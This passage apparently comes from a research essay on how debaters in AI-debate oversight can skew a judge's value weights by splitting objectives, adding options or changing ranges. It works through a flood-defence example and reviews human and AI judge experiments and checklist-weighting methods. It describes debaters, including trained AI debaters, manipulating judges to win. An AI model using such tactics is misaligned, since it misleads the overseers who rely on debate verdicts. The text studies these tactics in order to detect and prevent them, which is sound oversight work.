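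| 2, 1, 2 | 0.400 | 0.260 | 0.340 | −0.007 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 0.373 | 0.313 | 0.313 | 0.014 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0.440 | 0.247 | 0.313 | 0.031 |

After the wetland's advocate splits nature, the obvious reply is to split cost into construction and maintenance, but the wetland still leads by 0.007. The reply nearly restores the original trade-off between money and nature. Splitting nature had raised the implied value of a hectare from 168,000 to 224,000 euros, and splitting cost brings it back to 170,000. But much of the weight for the extra cost objective comes from homes, on which the wall is also better. The implied value of a protected home falls to 6,500 euros, compared with 8,400 before either split.

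If the wall's advocate also divides homes into two districts, each objective again has a third of the lines. The weights return to their original values, and the wall leads by 0.014.

A debater who only wants to win would do better to leave homes alone and split cost into three. The wall then leads by 0.031, compared with 0.014 before the first split. The debater could instead reply honestly that the 108 hectares of marsh and 72 of meadow are the wetland plan's 180 hectares of nature and belong on one line, but even if the judge fully accepts this, it only restores the lead of 0.014. The debater therefore has an incentive to answer one distortion with a larger one. The wall is the right winner for this judge, but after the cost split it would win on a cost weight of 0.44 instead of the judge's real weight of 0.40.

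The wetland's advocate can now split nature into three objectives, which puts the wetland back ahead by 0.016. Splitting cost into four then puts the wall ahead by 0.014. Because each split reverses the verdict, the debater who makes the last one wins.

In a long contest of this kind, the pull towards equal weights depends on each objective's share of the lines, so the total number of lines hardly matters. With homes on one line, the wall's advocate eventually needs about 1.35 lines of cost for every line of nature, since the wetland is further ahead on nature than the wall is on cost. Because neither side splits homes, the weight on homes falls from 0.313 towards 0.18, although both debaters would agree that protecting homes is the purpose of the project.

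Real debates would stop well before this. Judges would presumably lose patience with a fifth kind of maintenance cost, and each further split gains less than the one before. Debaters also run out of time. In their 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues gave each debater three turns and told them to keep each one within 100 words. But a short debate makes it more likely that one side splits an objective in its last turn and the other has no chance to answer.

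The rules on turns could therefore matter. Carro and colleagues found that in sequential debates, where the second debater sees the first one's speech before replying, the AI judge favoured the second debater in nearly every pairing of models. Simultaneous turns remove this advantage, but they also let each debater introduce a split in the final round that the other cannot answer.

### Whether opposing frames cancel

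Political scientists have studied a similar contest for decades in their work on framing. A frame is a way of presenting an issue that makes some considerations more prominent than others. Nelson, Clawson and Oxley (1997), in *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance*, showed people one of two news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally, which treated it either as a matter of free speech or as a threat to public order. People who saw the free speech report were more tolerant of the Klan, because the reports changed how much weight viewers gave to public order.

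Most early experiments gave each person only one frame. Sniderman and Theriault (2004), in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, gave some people opposing frames. These people were more likely to take the position that fitted their own principles than people who had read a single frame. This result is hopeful for debate because it suggests that a judge can still apply their existing weights when two debaters push in opposite directions.

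Later work supports a weaker version of that conclusion. *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (Chong and Druckman, 2007) tested many combinations of frames and found that competition altered framing effects without eliminating them. The quality of a frame mattered more than how often people encountered it, so a strong frame could outweigh a weak one even when people heard both sides. *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner) combined 138 experiments. On average, framing had medium-sized effects on political attitudes and emotions, but the effects were small in studies where frames competed, and effects on behaviour were negligible.

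Given these results, a debater probably can't rely on an effect seen without a reply to keep its full strength against an able opponent. The results are consistent with the counter-splitting calculation, in which a reply of the wrong size leaves some shift in the weights. In the flood case, one side has more to split, because a river has more kinds of habitat to name than a budget has kinds of cost.

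Splitting an objective differs from political framing, though. Somebody who hears about free speech knows that public order is the competing consideration. A judge who hears nature split into marsh and wet meadow has no obvious rival consideration to weigh against the second item, and the opponent has to recognise the split as a tactic before answering it. Political frames also often contain arguments that deserve some weight, whereas splitting nature adds no argument.

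In debates about facts, a good reply can keep people from being misled when there is something to cite. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment on COVID-19 claims, people with mainstream views about the pandemic went from the right answer to the wrong one in 23% of the sessions with a single AI adviser, but in only 9% of the debates. Both sides had reference sources, so a debater could answer a misleading claim with a better document. To answer a split, a debater has to argue about how the judge is thinking, which is probably harder to do in 100 words.

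### An experiment with human judges

Liu and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to testing the whole argument. They changed how debaters argued but kept the evidence the same. They used four detective stories with known solutions. In each, one AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both could interpret the evidence as they liked but had to stay within the facts of the story.

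The researchers wrote one plain debate for each story and then rewrote one side's arguments in four different ways:

- **Anchoring:** the debater used information from early in the debate to steer how the judge understood what came later.
- **Fallacies:** the debater used faulty reasoning, such as a false dilemma or a hasty generalisation.
- **Jargon:** the debater used technical or legal language that added nothing to the argument.
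- **Verbosity:** the debater argued at greater length and gave an extra supporting reason.

With two versions of each manipulation for each side, this produced 64 manipulated debates and four plain ones. After exclusions, 369 people each judged one debate, with a small bonus for naming the culprit. The manipulations moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), or about one judge in twelve. Moving a manipulation from one side to the other therefore changes the vote by about 17 points.

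The four separate estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None was statistically significant, because only some of the participants saw each manipulation. The result is good evidence that this general kind of presentation sways human judges, but it doesn't show which manipulation is responsible.

Liu and colleagues tried every manipulated debate on six AI judges. They kept a debate only if at least one judge moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away, and they regenerated the rest. The 8.6 points therefore come from manipulations that had already worked on at least one judge, and an ordinary attempt might have a smaller effect. But a debater trained to win would go through a similar selection.

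The opponent's speeches were also unchanged from the plain debate. The opponent's replies therefore addressed an argument the judge never saw, and nobody pointed out the fallacies or translated the jargon. An opponent who could respond might have reduced the effect, as competing frames do in politics, so the experiment does not test the premise that the opponent fails to undo the effect.

None of the four manipulations was a split or a change of range. Verbosity is the nearest, since a longer case with an extra reason resembles a longer list. But the stories had a correct answer that the evidence supported, and the judges were not trading one objective against another. Participants who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other explanations, but a council can't use physical evidence to determine what a hectare is worth.

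Liu and colleagues also report that judges were more accurate when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first (63% compared with 41%). Carro and colleagues found the reverse with an AI judge, where the second speaker had the advantage. However, Liu and colleagues fixed the speaking order within each story, and the culprit's accuser spoke first in only two of the four, so the gap may partly reflect which stories were easier.

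### What the judge notices

After giving a verdict, participants in Liu and colleagues' experiment answered questions about bias in the debate. Only 30% correctly identified the manipulated side, and 11% identified the type of manipulation. Those who identified the side had voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

The participants voted before they were asked about bias, so the results don't establish that noticing bias protects a judge. People who have rejected a debater's case may be more willing to call that debater biased. The low rate of detection is more informative, especially since jargon and bad logic are visible on the page. A split objective or an added option is much harder to notice, because the judge would have to imagine the list that the debater did not present.

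People can recognise the problem when they see both versions, as most of Frisch's students did with the health programmes. An opponent could set up the same comparison in one sentence by reading out the short list. Recognising a split may not be enough, though, because the residents and students in Hämäläinen and Alaja's study still showed the splitting bias after a warning. The premise that the judge doesn't notice is therefore plausible if the opponent stays silent, but uncertain otherwise.

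### Which verdicts would change

The formula gives a rough idea of how many judges a split could affect. Judges with L = 0.4 might all weigh cost against homes 4 to 3, as before, but differ in how much they care about nature. Splitting nature in two would then change the verdict from the wall to the wetland for every judge whose real weight on nature is between 0.21 and 0.32, which means valuing a hectare at between 93,000 and 165,000 euros. Judges below that range choose the wall with either list, and judges above it choose the wetland.

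That is a wide range for a change that adds no information. But if the wall's advocate replies by splitting cost, only judges with a real weight between 0.29 and 0.32 (those who value a hectare at between 143,000 and 165,000 euros) still choose the wrong plan. Even this incomplete reply shrinks the range by nearly three quarters. Whether the shift is large enough depends heavily on whether the opponent answers, so the premises cannot be judged separately.

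A debater can also combine the two moves. If the wetland's advocate splits the nature objective and mentions the 90 million euro scheme, the wetland leads by 0.149 with a judge who has L = 0.4 and does not adjust for the longer cost scale. This lead is more than twice the lead from the split alone. The wall's advocate would then have to explain two separate effects before the judge votes.

The 2025 debates on moral questions and matters of opinion suggest that many verdicts are harder to change than this. Carro and colleagues had the same AI judge decide each question many times, with different models arguing, and on a typical question it chose the same answer in about 85% of the debates. Presentation can only matter when a judge is close to undecided, and on most of these questions this judge evidently wasn't. However, the debaters were not trying to split objectives, and half of the questions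 may have had an answer that most people would accept.

AI debaters may also be more persuasive than the people in most of the older experiments. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to change opinions on British political issues in text conversations. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. The advantage seems to come from how much AI writes. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and when the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching.

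Across the conditions, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. If that holds for claims that repeat one another, splitting would have a second advantage, since it turns one fact about 180 hectares into several claims about marsh, meadow and other habitats. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test this. Their persuaders also had no opponent, whereas two AI debaters with the same word limit could write the same amount.

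Most of the effect on opinions had faded when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. For AI, it fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. This would be reassuring in a year-long election campaign, but it doesn't help a debate judge, who gives the verdict as soon as the speeches end.

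## Whether AI judges show the same effects

If developers train AI systems through debate, AI judges will probably decide most debates, because training needs far more verdicts than people can supply. The experiments on splitting objectives and changing ranges used human judges, and their results may not apply to AI judges.

In the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, debates about facts helped people but had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after it read the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%.

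These figures are hard to compare with the human ones because the AI judges already knew most of the answers, whereas about half the people held a mistaken belief about the general topic, and their accuracy started at 41%. When the researchers instructed AI judges to hold a correct or a mistaken belief, accuracy started near 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50% to 60% and GPT-4o's from 54% to 61%, but made little difference to three other leading models.

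Adding judges also helped human judging more than AI judging. When groups of people voted, with votes weighted by confidence, their accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant gain. Copies of one model probably share many errors, which voting can't cancel.

None of these debates required a judge to trade one objective against another. For value weights, three things could go wrong, and they need separate evidence:

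- An AI judge might give more weight to something that comes in more parts.
- Its trade-offs might change with the setting or with the other options.
- The formula that combines its answers might favour a split objective even if every answer is correct.

### The same evidence in more pieces

The closest test of splitting divided evidence rather than objectives. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, asked four small language models about disputed claims and supplied passages of evidence, called records. They presented 160 words from a single document either as one record or as four 40-word records in the same order, and measured how much probability the model gave to the answer those words supported.

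Splitting the record raised that probability by 10 to 33 percentage points, depending on the model and the set of questions. Merging passages from four different sources into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points. Liu, Zhou and Wang also found that extending a record from 40 words to the full 160 raised the probability less than splitting the same 160 words into four, in seven of the eight combinations of model and question set.

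Part of the effect came from formatting, since four records have more headers and labels than one. The researchers therefore ran a version in which both prompts had six record slots and the same total length, and the passages filled either one slot or four. All the effects kept their direction but shrank to between 0.6 and 13.3 points. The formatting effect still matters in a debate, because a debater can also add headings and bullet points.

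The direction of the effect was less consistent in a further test with fictional products, which also used the matched slots. Four passages restated the same three facts from an advertising campaign. Splitting them into separate records helped the product by 10 to 27 points with three of the models but hurt it by 4 points with the fourth, Mistral-7B. The order of the records could matter even more. When the passages came from four independent sources, separate records helped the product by 41 points with Qwen3-8B in one order and hurt it by 50 in the reverse order.

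A model that counts records when weighing evidence could be making a reasonable guess from incomplete information, because four records may come from four independent sources, which should count for more than one. But the number of lines on a list of objectives doesn't affect what a hectare is worth, so a model could count records and still weight objectives consistently.

### Choices that depend on the setting

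Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had 12 language models choose between standard and premium versions of 100 products, such as a chef's knife. Most questions included a cue from consumer research. Some of these cues encourage people to see a purchase as a treat, and others as a practical task. Across 140,000 trials, the average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the cue suggested a treat as when it suggested a practical task.

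Some of this shift is legitimate, because a buyer who calls the purchase a treat tells the model something about what they want. That cue had the largest effect, raising premium choices by 248%. But paying with a gift card instead of from a bank account also raised premium choices by 36%, which shouldn't matter because the buyer keeps any unspent balance either way.

In people, such cues are supposed to work by making price matter less and quality matter more. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov tested this in models by varying the price and quality of the premium version and measuring how strongly the models' choices responded. Only 26% of the combinations of model and cue showed both changes. Another 12% showed the reverse of both, and in the remaining 62% the model became more sensitive to both price and quality, or less sensitive to both. These percentages cover ten models and exclude the commercial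 GPT and Gemini models, which did not provide the data needed for the calculation.

A cue can therefore make a model more likely to choose an option without changing the weights it gives to objectives in the way the choice suggests. In the flood case, an AI judge might switch to the wetland while still trading euros against hectares at much the same rate as before, and a council that checked only that rate would miss the cue's effect.

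Cues had more effect when the model was unsure without one, which is a concern for a decision as close as the flood case. Larger models weren't consistently more resistant, and the largest Gemma 3 model was about three times as sensitive as the smallest. Step-by-step reasoning increased the effect in two of the four Qwen 3 models tested.

The cues changed the story around a purchase but not the options or their ranges. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) changed the options. They tested Jev, a commercial model that reads a text and assigns a probability to each label on a list. For each text, they compared the odds between the correct label and the most probable wrong label before and after adding another label.

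Every kind of added label changed the odds, typically by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7 after allowing for random variation between calls. Even unrelated labels that received at most 0.1% of the probability had an effect. The 90 million euro pumping scheme could affect an AI judge similarly.

A debater would also need to know which way the odds will move. With unrelated labels, the shifts went in both directions and nearly cancelled out on average. A label that resembled the wrong answer took probability from it and improved the correct answer's odds by about 10%. By analogy, the pumping scheme would take support from the wall, which it resembles, and help the wetland. But these results come from sorting bank customers' questions by topic, which is a very different task from weighing money against nature.

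Rajput and colleagues also added a paraphrase of the wrong answer, which is close to splitting an option in two. The two versions together got 36% of the probability, compared with 34% for the original alone, so the split had almost no effect. It had a much larger effect with Kev-4B, which scores each label separately and then divides the scores by their total, so it can't recognise a near-duplicate as a model that sees the whole list can. With Kev-4B, the paraphrase cut the correct answer's odds against the two wrong versions by about 43%.

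A model's judgment of one item can also depend on the other items it judges at the same time. To save money, developers often ask a model to grade many items in one prompt. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gave five models with 4–9 billion parameters the same 2,000 items per task in different random batches of 25. A new batch changed 11–22% of decisions about harmful comments and students' short answers. For models with 14–32 billion parameters, it changed 6–15%. Star ratings were easier to judge, and only 2.9–3.9% of those decisions changed. Overall accuracy barely changed on any task, so measuring it would not have revealed the problem.

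This is weak evidence of a range effect, because most of the change came from the order of the items and much less from which items were in the batch. But it shows how a small influence can change many verdicts. Xie and Alanwar calculate that if the pass mark is at the median score, a context that contributes 1% of the variation in scores changes 4.5% of decisions. More than half of the changed decisions remained even after taking a majority vote over nine orderings of each batch.

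None of these four experiments asked an AI judge to weight an objective first as a whole and then in parts. They do not show whether AI judges have the splitting bias that people have, or whether AI judges adjust value weights to the range.

### Splitting by arithmetic

An unbiased judge can still produce a biased total. Developers often have an AI judge score answers against a checklist, called a rubric. The judge decides which items an answer meets, and a formula adds up their weights. The simplest formula weights every item equally, so an objective split into k items counts k times as much as before relative to any other item. This is the anchor-and-adjust formula with L = 1, except that the developer, not the judge, sets the equal weights.

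Suppose the city's checklist asks whether a plan costs under 30 million euros, protects at least 3,500 homes and provides at least 100 hectares of nature. The wall meets two of the three items and the wetland meets one. The wetland's advocate then replaces the nature item with two items, at least 60 hectares of marsh and at least 40 hectares of wet meadow, so each plan meets two of four. If the advocate also divides the marsh item into reed marsh and sedge marsh, with thresholds the wetland meets, the wetland wins by three items to two, even though the judge has answered every question correctly.

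A yes-or-no item also has an implicit range, set by its threshold. Raising the cost limit from 30 million to 50 million euros lets both plans pass, so cost no longer affects the result. A debater who can't remove an unfavourable objective from the checklist can get the same effect by proposing a threshold that both plans meet.

### Weights that discount correlated items

Researchers who design checklists know that overlapping items count the same thing more than once. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) propose Recursive Rubric Decomposition, which deliberately splits items. A language model writes a checklist after seeing eight sample answers, then splits any item that more than two of those answers meet. A filter removes new items that substantially overlap with existing ones. On one benchmark, the average checklist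 grew from 7.4 items to about 20.

To stop related items from dominating, Shen and colleagues set the weights with the formula

w ∝ Σ^(−1/2) **1**

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the scores on different items vary together, and **1** is a list of ones. Items that tend to rise and fall together get less weight each. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult answer pairs, GPT-4o chose the better answer 73.3% of the time with these weights, compared with 70.0% when the same items had equal weights.

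The formula reduces the gain from splitting but does not remove it. Suppose k items have the same variance as the others, a correlation of ρ with one another, and no correlation with the rest of the list. Their total weight is then k/√(1 + (k − 1)ρ) times the weight of one other item. The table gives this total for several values.

| Parts (k) | Equal weights | Discounted, ρ = 0.5 | Discounted, ρ near 1 |
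|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.63 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.12 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.53 | 2.00 |

So four near-copies of an item still count twice as much as one. A stronger discount, using Σ^(−1) instead of Σ^(−1/2), would make the four together count only as much as one. If all items were equally informative, it would also minimise Shen and colleagues' bound on the judge's error. They chose Σ^(−1/2) because they can't measure how informative each item is without human verdicts.

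A debater who helps write the checklist can avoid even this discount by listing marsh and wet meadow as separate items. They don't overlap, so both would probably pass the filter. If some of the sample plans restore only marsh and others only meadow, the two scores may be uncorrelated, and nature gets the full double weight. Correlation shows whether plans that do well on one item also do well on another, but not whether the judge regards the two items as one objective. The formula can also reduce the weight of objectives the council cares about separately, such as cost and homes, if the cheaper plans in the sample also protect more homes, as the wall does.

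### Weights from pairwise comparisons

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, ask a language model which item in each pair of checklist items is more important. Their method is close to the analytic hierarchy process but uses a single fixed ratio, α. If the model prefers the same item in both orders of presentation, that item counts as α times as important as the other. Otherwise the two count as equal. If the answers contradict one another too much, the model reconsiders them.

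On six benchmarks, the resulting weights matched the preferred answer 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points more often than equal weights did. They also outperformed Shen and colleagues' weights by 0.2 to 1.8 points, although Yang and colleagues chose α separately for each benchmark, which may have helped.

Whether pairwise comparison corrects a split depends on whether the parts lose rank. Suppose α is 2 and the model first judges cost, homes and nature equally important, giving each a weight of 1/3. A debater then splits nature into marsh and wet meadow, and the model judges cost and homes more important than either part. The weights are now in the ratio 2 : 2 : 1 : 1, so nature's total correctly stays at 1/3. But if the debater splits nature into four parts, the ratio is 2 : 2 : 1 : 1 : 1 : 1 and nature's total rises to 1/2. Each part falls only one step below cost and homes, however small it is,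 so a debater can offset the lower rank by adding parts. In general, k parts that each rank one step below a rival item together outweigh it once k exceeds α.

The wording of the items also matters. Yang and colleagues instruct the model to rank duplicates and vague general items below specific, unique ones. This would stop a debater from adding "good for the environment" alongside marsh and wet meadow, but it would also rank "at least 60 hectares of marsh" above an opponent's "reasonable cost". The model is also told to rank anything the original question explicitly requires above general signs of quality, which offers some protection. A council that names its three objectives in the question therefore leaves a debater less room to exploit the preference for specific items.

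Neither method has been tested on checklists written by a debater trying to make a particular answer win. The checklists in these experiments came from experts, survey articles or language models. Both methods also weight individual items, so an objective's total weight still depends on how many items it has.

Grouping the items by objective would address this. Liu, Zhou and Wang propose a similar method for evidence, in which all the records from one source together make a single limited contribution, but someone has to supply the groups. They prove that no rule can always recover the right groups from the text alone if the same text could have come from different groupings. Similarly, a reader can't tell from the words "marsh" and "wet meadow" whether a judge regards them as one objective or two. A debater who chooses the groups could put cost and homes together as "the economic case".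 If each group had equal weight, the wall's score on the original checklist would then fall from two thirds to a half, level with the wetland.

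## How to catch a shift and elicit weights that resist it

An analyst can catch a shift by asking the judge for weights in more than one way and comparing the exchange rates the answers imply, as in the side-by-side test.

### The price of a hectare

The exchange rate between nature and money is

euros per hectare = (weight on nature / hectares in its range) / (weight on cost / euros in its range)

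This price stays the same if the judge follows the two consistency rules. Splitting the nature objective doesn't change the numerator, and doubling the cost range doubles both the weight and the euros in the denominator, so the two cancel. Renormalising changes the numerator and denominator by the same factor. The table shows what happens when the judge is inconsistent.

| Presentation | Cost | Homes | Nature | Euros per hectare |
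|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's real preferences | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 150,000 |
| Nature on two lines, L = 0.4 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 224,000 |
| Cost range doubled, weights unchanged | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 300,000 |
| Both changes, L = 0.4 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 447,000 |

The third row has the same weights as the first, so a council that looked only at weights would notice nothing.

This check takes one division and a minute of the judge's time, and it can expose very large errors. Marttunen and colleagues describe a wind farm study in which one stakeholder gave seven times as much weight to a single point of public acceptance, on a scale from 1 to 10, as to a difference of 117 million euros in investment costs. Those weights imply that one point is worth 819 million euros, a figure the stakeholder is unlikely to have accepted.

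Smaller shifts are harder to spot. A council member who is sure only that 20,000 euros a hectare is too little and 500,000 too much would accept every price in the table. This judge needs to compare one price implied by their weights with another. The split list allows this because at L = 0.4 the weights price marsh at 204,000 euros a hectare and meadow at 253,000, although the judge values them equally. A judge who finds that difference odd has noticed the pull towards equal weights without seeing the shorter list.

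The price also magnifies ordinary inconsistency in people's answers. If nature's weight drifts from 0.30 to 0.33 between two sessions, the price rises by 15%, and an analyst might wrongly attribute the rise to the presentation.

A debater who knows about the check can prepare the judge to accept a higher price. The debater could restate 224,000 euros a hectare as about 22 euros a square metre, which sounds cheap, and could truthfully report that another city paid 250,000 euros a hectare, which would make the figure look normal. The council should choose the unit in advance and ask the judge for a price before the speeches.

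### Weighing the whole and its parts

For the sum check, the analyst asks for weights twice, first with nature as a single item and then with marsh and wet meadow listed separately. A judge with L = 0.4 gives nature 0.313 the first time and marsh and wet meadow a total of 0.380 the second, which is 0.067 too much. Pöyhönen proposed in 1998 that analysts ask such extra questions throughout a real decision and have the decision-maker explain any inconsistency.

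The check requires judges to assign weights twice, and it can miss a shift if they remember their first answers. A judge who remembers giving nature 30 points can divide those 30 between marsh and meadow, even if they would otherwise have given the two a different total. Asking unrelated questions between the two lists makes this less likely.

The check also covers only the objective the analyst tests. The wetland's advocate could leave nature alone and merge cost and homes into "the economic case", so merged headings need testing too. Or the advocate could argue that the parts include something the whole left out, in which case the totals need not match. If a failed check cancels the verdict, a debater who expects to lose can split an objective just to make the judge look inconsistent. A failed check should therefore lead to another question for the judge, and never settle the debate by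 itself.

The analyst could also estimate the underlying weight with Jacobi and Hobbs's correction, but showing judges the conflict lets them decide. Aubert, Schmid and Lienert (2023), in *Can online interfaces enhance learning for public decision-making?*, tried this in an online survey about wastewater with 769 respondents who matched the Swiss population in age and gender. One feature compared people's swing weights with their tradeoff weights for ten objectives and let them reconsider if the two disagreed. People who had this feature did better on a test of the facts, but they found it demanding and believed they had learned less. Aubert and colleagues say that measuring how people form preferences remains difficult, so the experiment is better evidence that the public can cope with such a comparison than that the comparison improves their weights.

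They also cite an experiment in which prompting experts to think harder barely changed their first probability estimates, so a judge probably needs to see the specific numbers that conflict.

### Telling a shift from ordinary inconsistency

Judges give different weights on different days even when the list stays the same. Lienert, Duygan and Zheng (2016), in *Preference stability over time with multiple elicitation methods*, compared two methods by repeatedly questioning stakeholders about a Swiss water infrastructure decision. Weights changed over time with both methods. According to *Stability of willingness-to-pay for coastal management*, studies that question people at two different times generally find significant differences in their preferences.

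Suppose one judge's weight on nature varies between sittings with a standard deviation of 0.03. The difference between two sittings then has a standard deviation of about 0.042. If the analyst flags a judge whenever the split total exceeds the single weight by more than 0.05, a judge with no splitting bias is flagged 12% of the time, and a judge with L = 0.4 only 65% of the time. Raising the threshold to 0.083 cuts false alarms to 2.5%, but the analyst then catches the biased judge just 35% of the time.

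If the analyst averages four sittings with each list and keeps the threshold at 0.05, the false alarm rate falls to about 1% and the detection rate rises to 78%. Few council members would sit through the eight rounds of weighting this requires, but an AI judge could easily do so, provided that each round uses a copy of the model that has not seen the earlier answers.

The analyst won't know in advance that the standard deviation is 0.03, and needs to repeat an identical list at least once to estimate it. Asking how sure the judge feels may also help. Brouwer, Logar and Sheremet (2016), in *Choice Consistency and Preference Stability in Test-Retests of Discrete Choice Experiment*, gave the same people the same choices three times over two years, and they were more consistent in choices they felt certain about. A large gap between two confident answers is therefore better evidence of a shift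 than the same gap between two guesses.

The gap between sittings has to be a compromise, because judges remember their answers after ten minutes and may have changed their minds for good reasons after a month. In a debate, the judge should weight both lists before the speeches or both after them. If the judge weights the short list before the debate and the long list after it, the analyst can't separate the effect of the split from the effect of what the judge learned.

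### Changing the range on purpose

To test for range insensitivity, the analyst repeats the weighting with one range changed. The change should be large, so that noise will rarely hide a failure or look like one. A judge who gives cost a weight of 0.4 over a range of 40 million euros should give it 0.571 over 80 million. If the judge says 0.4 again, the answer is 0.171 too low, about four times the standard deviation of an ordinary difference in the example above. But if the range grows only from 40 to 50 million, the correct weight is 0.455, and a shortfall of 0.055 could easily be chance.

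A large change to the cost range can itself cause a false alarm, because a judge with good reason to dread a 90 million euro bill will look inconsistent to an analyst who assumes linear values. The analyst can avoid this by asking about costs between 20 and 40 million euros, the range that includes both the wall and the wetland.

The test requires another round of weighting, and the judge will want to know where the 90 million came from. It also gives the judge the number that the wetland's advocate would most like them to hear. If the advocate mentions the pumping scheme early, the judge will have 90 million in mind during both weightings, and the two prices may then agree even though both are too high. To guard against this, the analyst should get one set of weights before the debate starts and ask why if the price later changes. The speeches may have given the judge good reasons to change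 it.

### A second judge with a different tree

The analyst can also give a second judge a tree with a different structure. This removes the problem of memory, but two people care about different things, so the trees may not be the cause of a gap between their weights. If judges' weights on nature have a standard deviation of 0.10, the analyst needs about 35 judges per tree for an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.067 at the usual 5% significance level, and a city council cannot supply 70 judges. With one judge per tree, ordinary inconsistency and honest disagreement would both constantly cause false alarms.

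AI judges suit this check much better. Two fresh copies of a model start with the same dispositions, so if copies given different trees differ consistently over many runs, the tree is the likely cause. Copies also share their errors, which does no harm when comparing two trees, though it makes pooling their judgments a poor way to reach a correct answer.

The speeches are the weak point of this test, because a judge whose tree has one line for nature will still hear about two things if the wetland's advocate keeps talking about marsh and wet meadow. The analyst could rewrite the speeches with neutral labels, though this might remove an argument along with a label, or collect both judges' weights before the debate.

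### How far a weight has to move

One check needs no further answers from the judge at all. The analyst works out how much a weight must change before the verdict does, scaling the other weights in proportion. Let w be the weight on nature. Cost and homes share the rest in the ratio 4 to 3, and the wall's advantages on them are 0.50 and 0.25, so the wall's lead is

(4/7 × 0.50 + 3/7 × 0.25)(1 − w) − 0.80w = 0.393(1 − w) − 0.80w

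The lead reaches zero at w = 0.329, so the weight on nature has to rise only from 0.30 to about 0.33. By the same method, the weight on cost would have to fall from 0.40 to 0.355, or the weight on homes from 0.30 to 0.19.

Nature's margin of 0.029 is less than half the shift that a two-way split causes at L = 0.4. Ordinary inconsistency alone, with a standard deviation of 0.03, would lead this judge to choose the wetland in about 16% of sittings. The council might do better to treat the plans as nearly tied than to keep looking for the right weight.

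This calculation should come first because it takes little effort. A wide margin makes the other checks unnecessary and most false alarms harmless. In the Swiss study by Lienert and colleagues, weights changed over time, yet one decentralised system ranked first or second in 92% of the weighting exercises. If the flood wall stayed ahead until a hectare was worth 450,000 euros, it would still be ahead after both changes in the first table were made together.

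A debater can make the margin misleading by changing a range. On the 80 million cost scale, the wetland wins once nature's weight passes 0.238. A judge who still gives nature 0.30 seems to prefer the wetland by a margin of 0.062, more than twice the wall's earlier lead. The analyst should therefore state the margin as a price. If a protected home is worth 7,500 euros, the wetland wins when a hectare is worth more than 172,000 euros, and this figure is the same on both cost scales.

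### Settling the list before the debate

It would be better to prevent debaters from shifting weights in the first place. Researchers have tested several ways of getting better weights from people, including swing and tradeoff questions, tradeoffs with two reference attributes, and training. Analysts have also hidden sub-objectives from participants in real decisions. None of this work involved debaters, so using these methods in AI debate is still a proposal. The rules below for fixing and changing the list of objectives are entirely proposals.

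The council would settle the objectives, attributes and ranges before it assigns sides to the debaters. The ranges should cover every outcome the council considers plausible, as in Monat's global scales, so that new options seldom fall outside them.

If a new option widens a range, nobody has to ask the judge for new weights, which people adjust badly. When the 90 million euro scheme doubles the cost range, the analyst doubles the weight on cost and renormalises, which leaves the price of a hectare unchanged. The judge may still need to say whether euros above 50 million count for more than euros below it, but the answer can't change the order of the wall and the wetland, because neither costs more than 40 million.

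A list may still be bad even if nobody can change it. If the official who drafts it gives nature two lines, a judge with L = 0.4 will favour the wetland before the debate starts. The council should run the sum check on its own draft before the debaters are involved. If it wants an AI system to help with the drafting, it should not use one that will later argue a side.

Hämäläinen and Alaja suggest using a balanced structure to eliminate the bias. Splitting every objective into two lines gives the same weights as keeping each on one line. But this may require inventing a second kind of cost, and the judge still leans towards giving the three objectives equal weight. Marttunen and colleagues advise analysts to look for ways to simplify lists of more than 15 objectives. They also warn against deep trees, because every extra level adds difficult comparisons and another chance for the branches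 to become unbalanced.

### Changes during the debate

A completely frozen list would shut out real discoveries. If the council forgot that the wetland filters drinking water, a debater should be able to point that out. The rules could let debaters propose a change only if they present the old and new versions together and state any outcome that the new version adds. The judge can then apply the side-by-side test.

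If the proposal adds no outcome, the parts should share the weight of the whole. Marsh and wet meadow would share nature's 0.30 with any other habitats the debater names. If the proposal adds an outcome, the judge would weight the objectives again, first with the new outcome listed under the existing objective ("nature, including cleaner drinking water"). If it only changes a range, the analyst would convert the weights by arithmetic. For AI judges that score plans against a checklist, the rule that parts share the weight of the whole would cap each objective's total at the weight the council gave it. The correlation-aware formula does not impose this cap.

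Each proposal takes up the judge's time, so a debater could wear the judge down with a dozen of them. Limiting each side to one would prevent that, but it would encourage debaters to combine a split and a discovery in a single proposal, which the opponent would then have to separate. A judge who weights the list again may also change the weight on nature through ordinary inconsistency, for reasons unrelated to the proposal.

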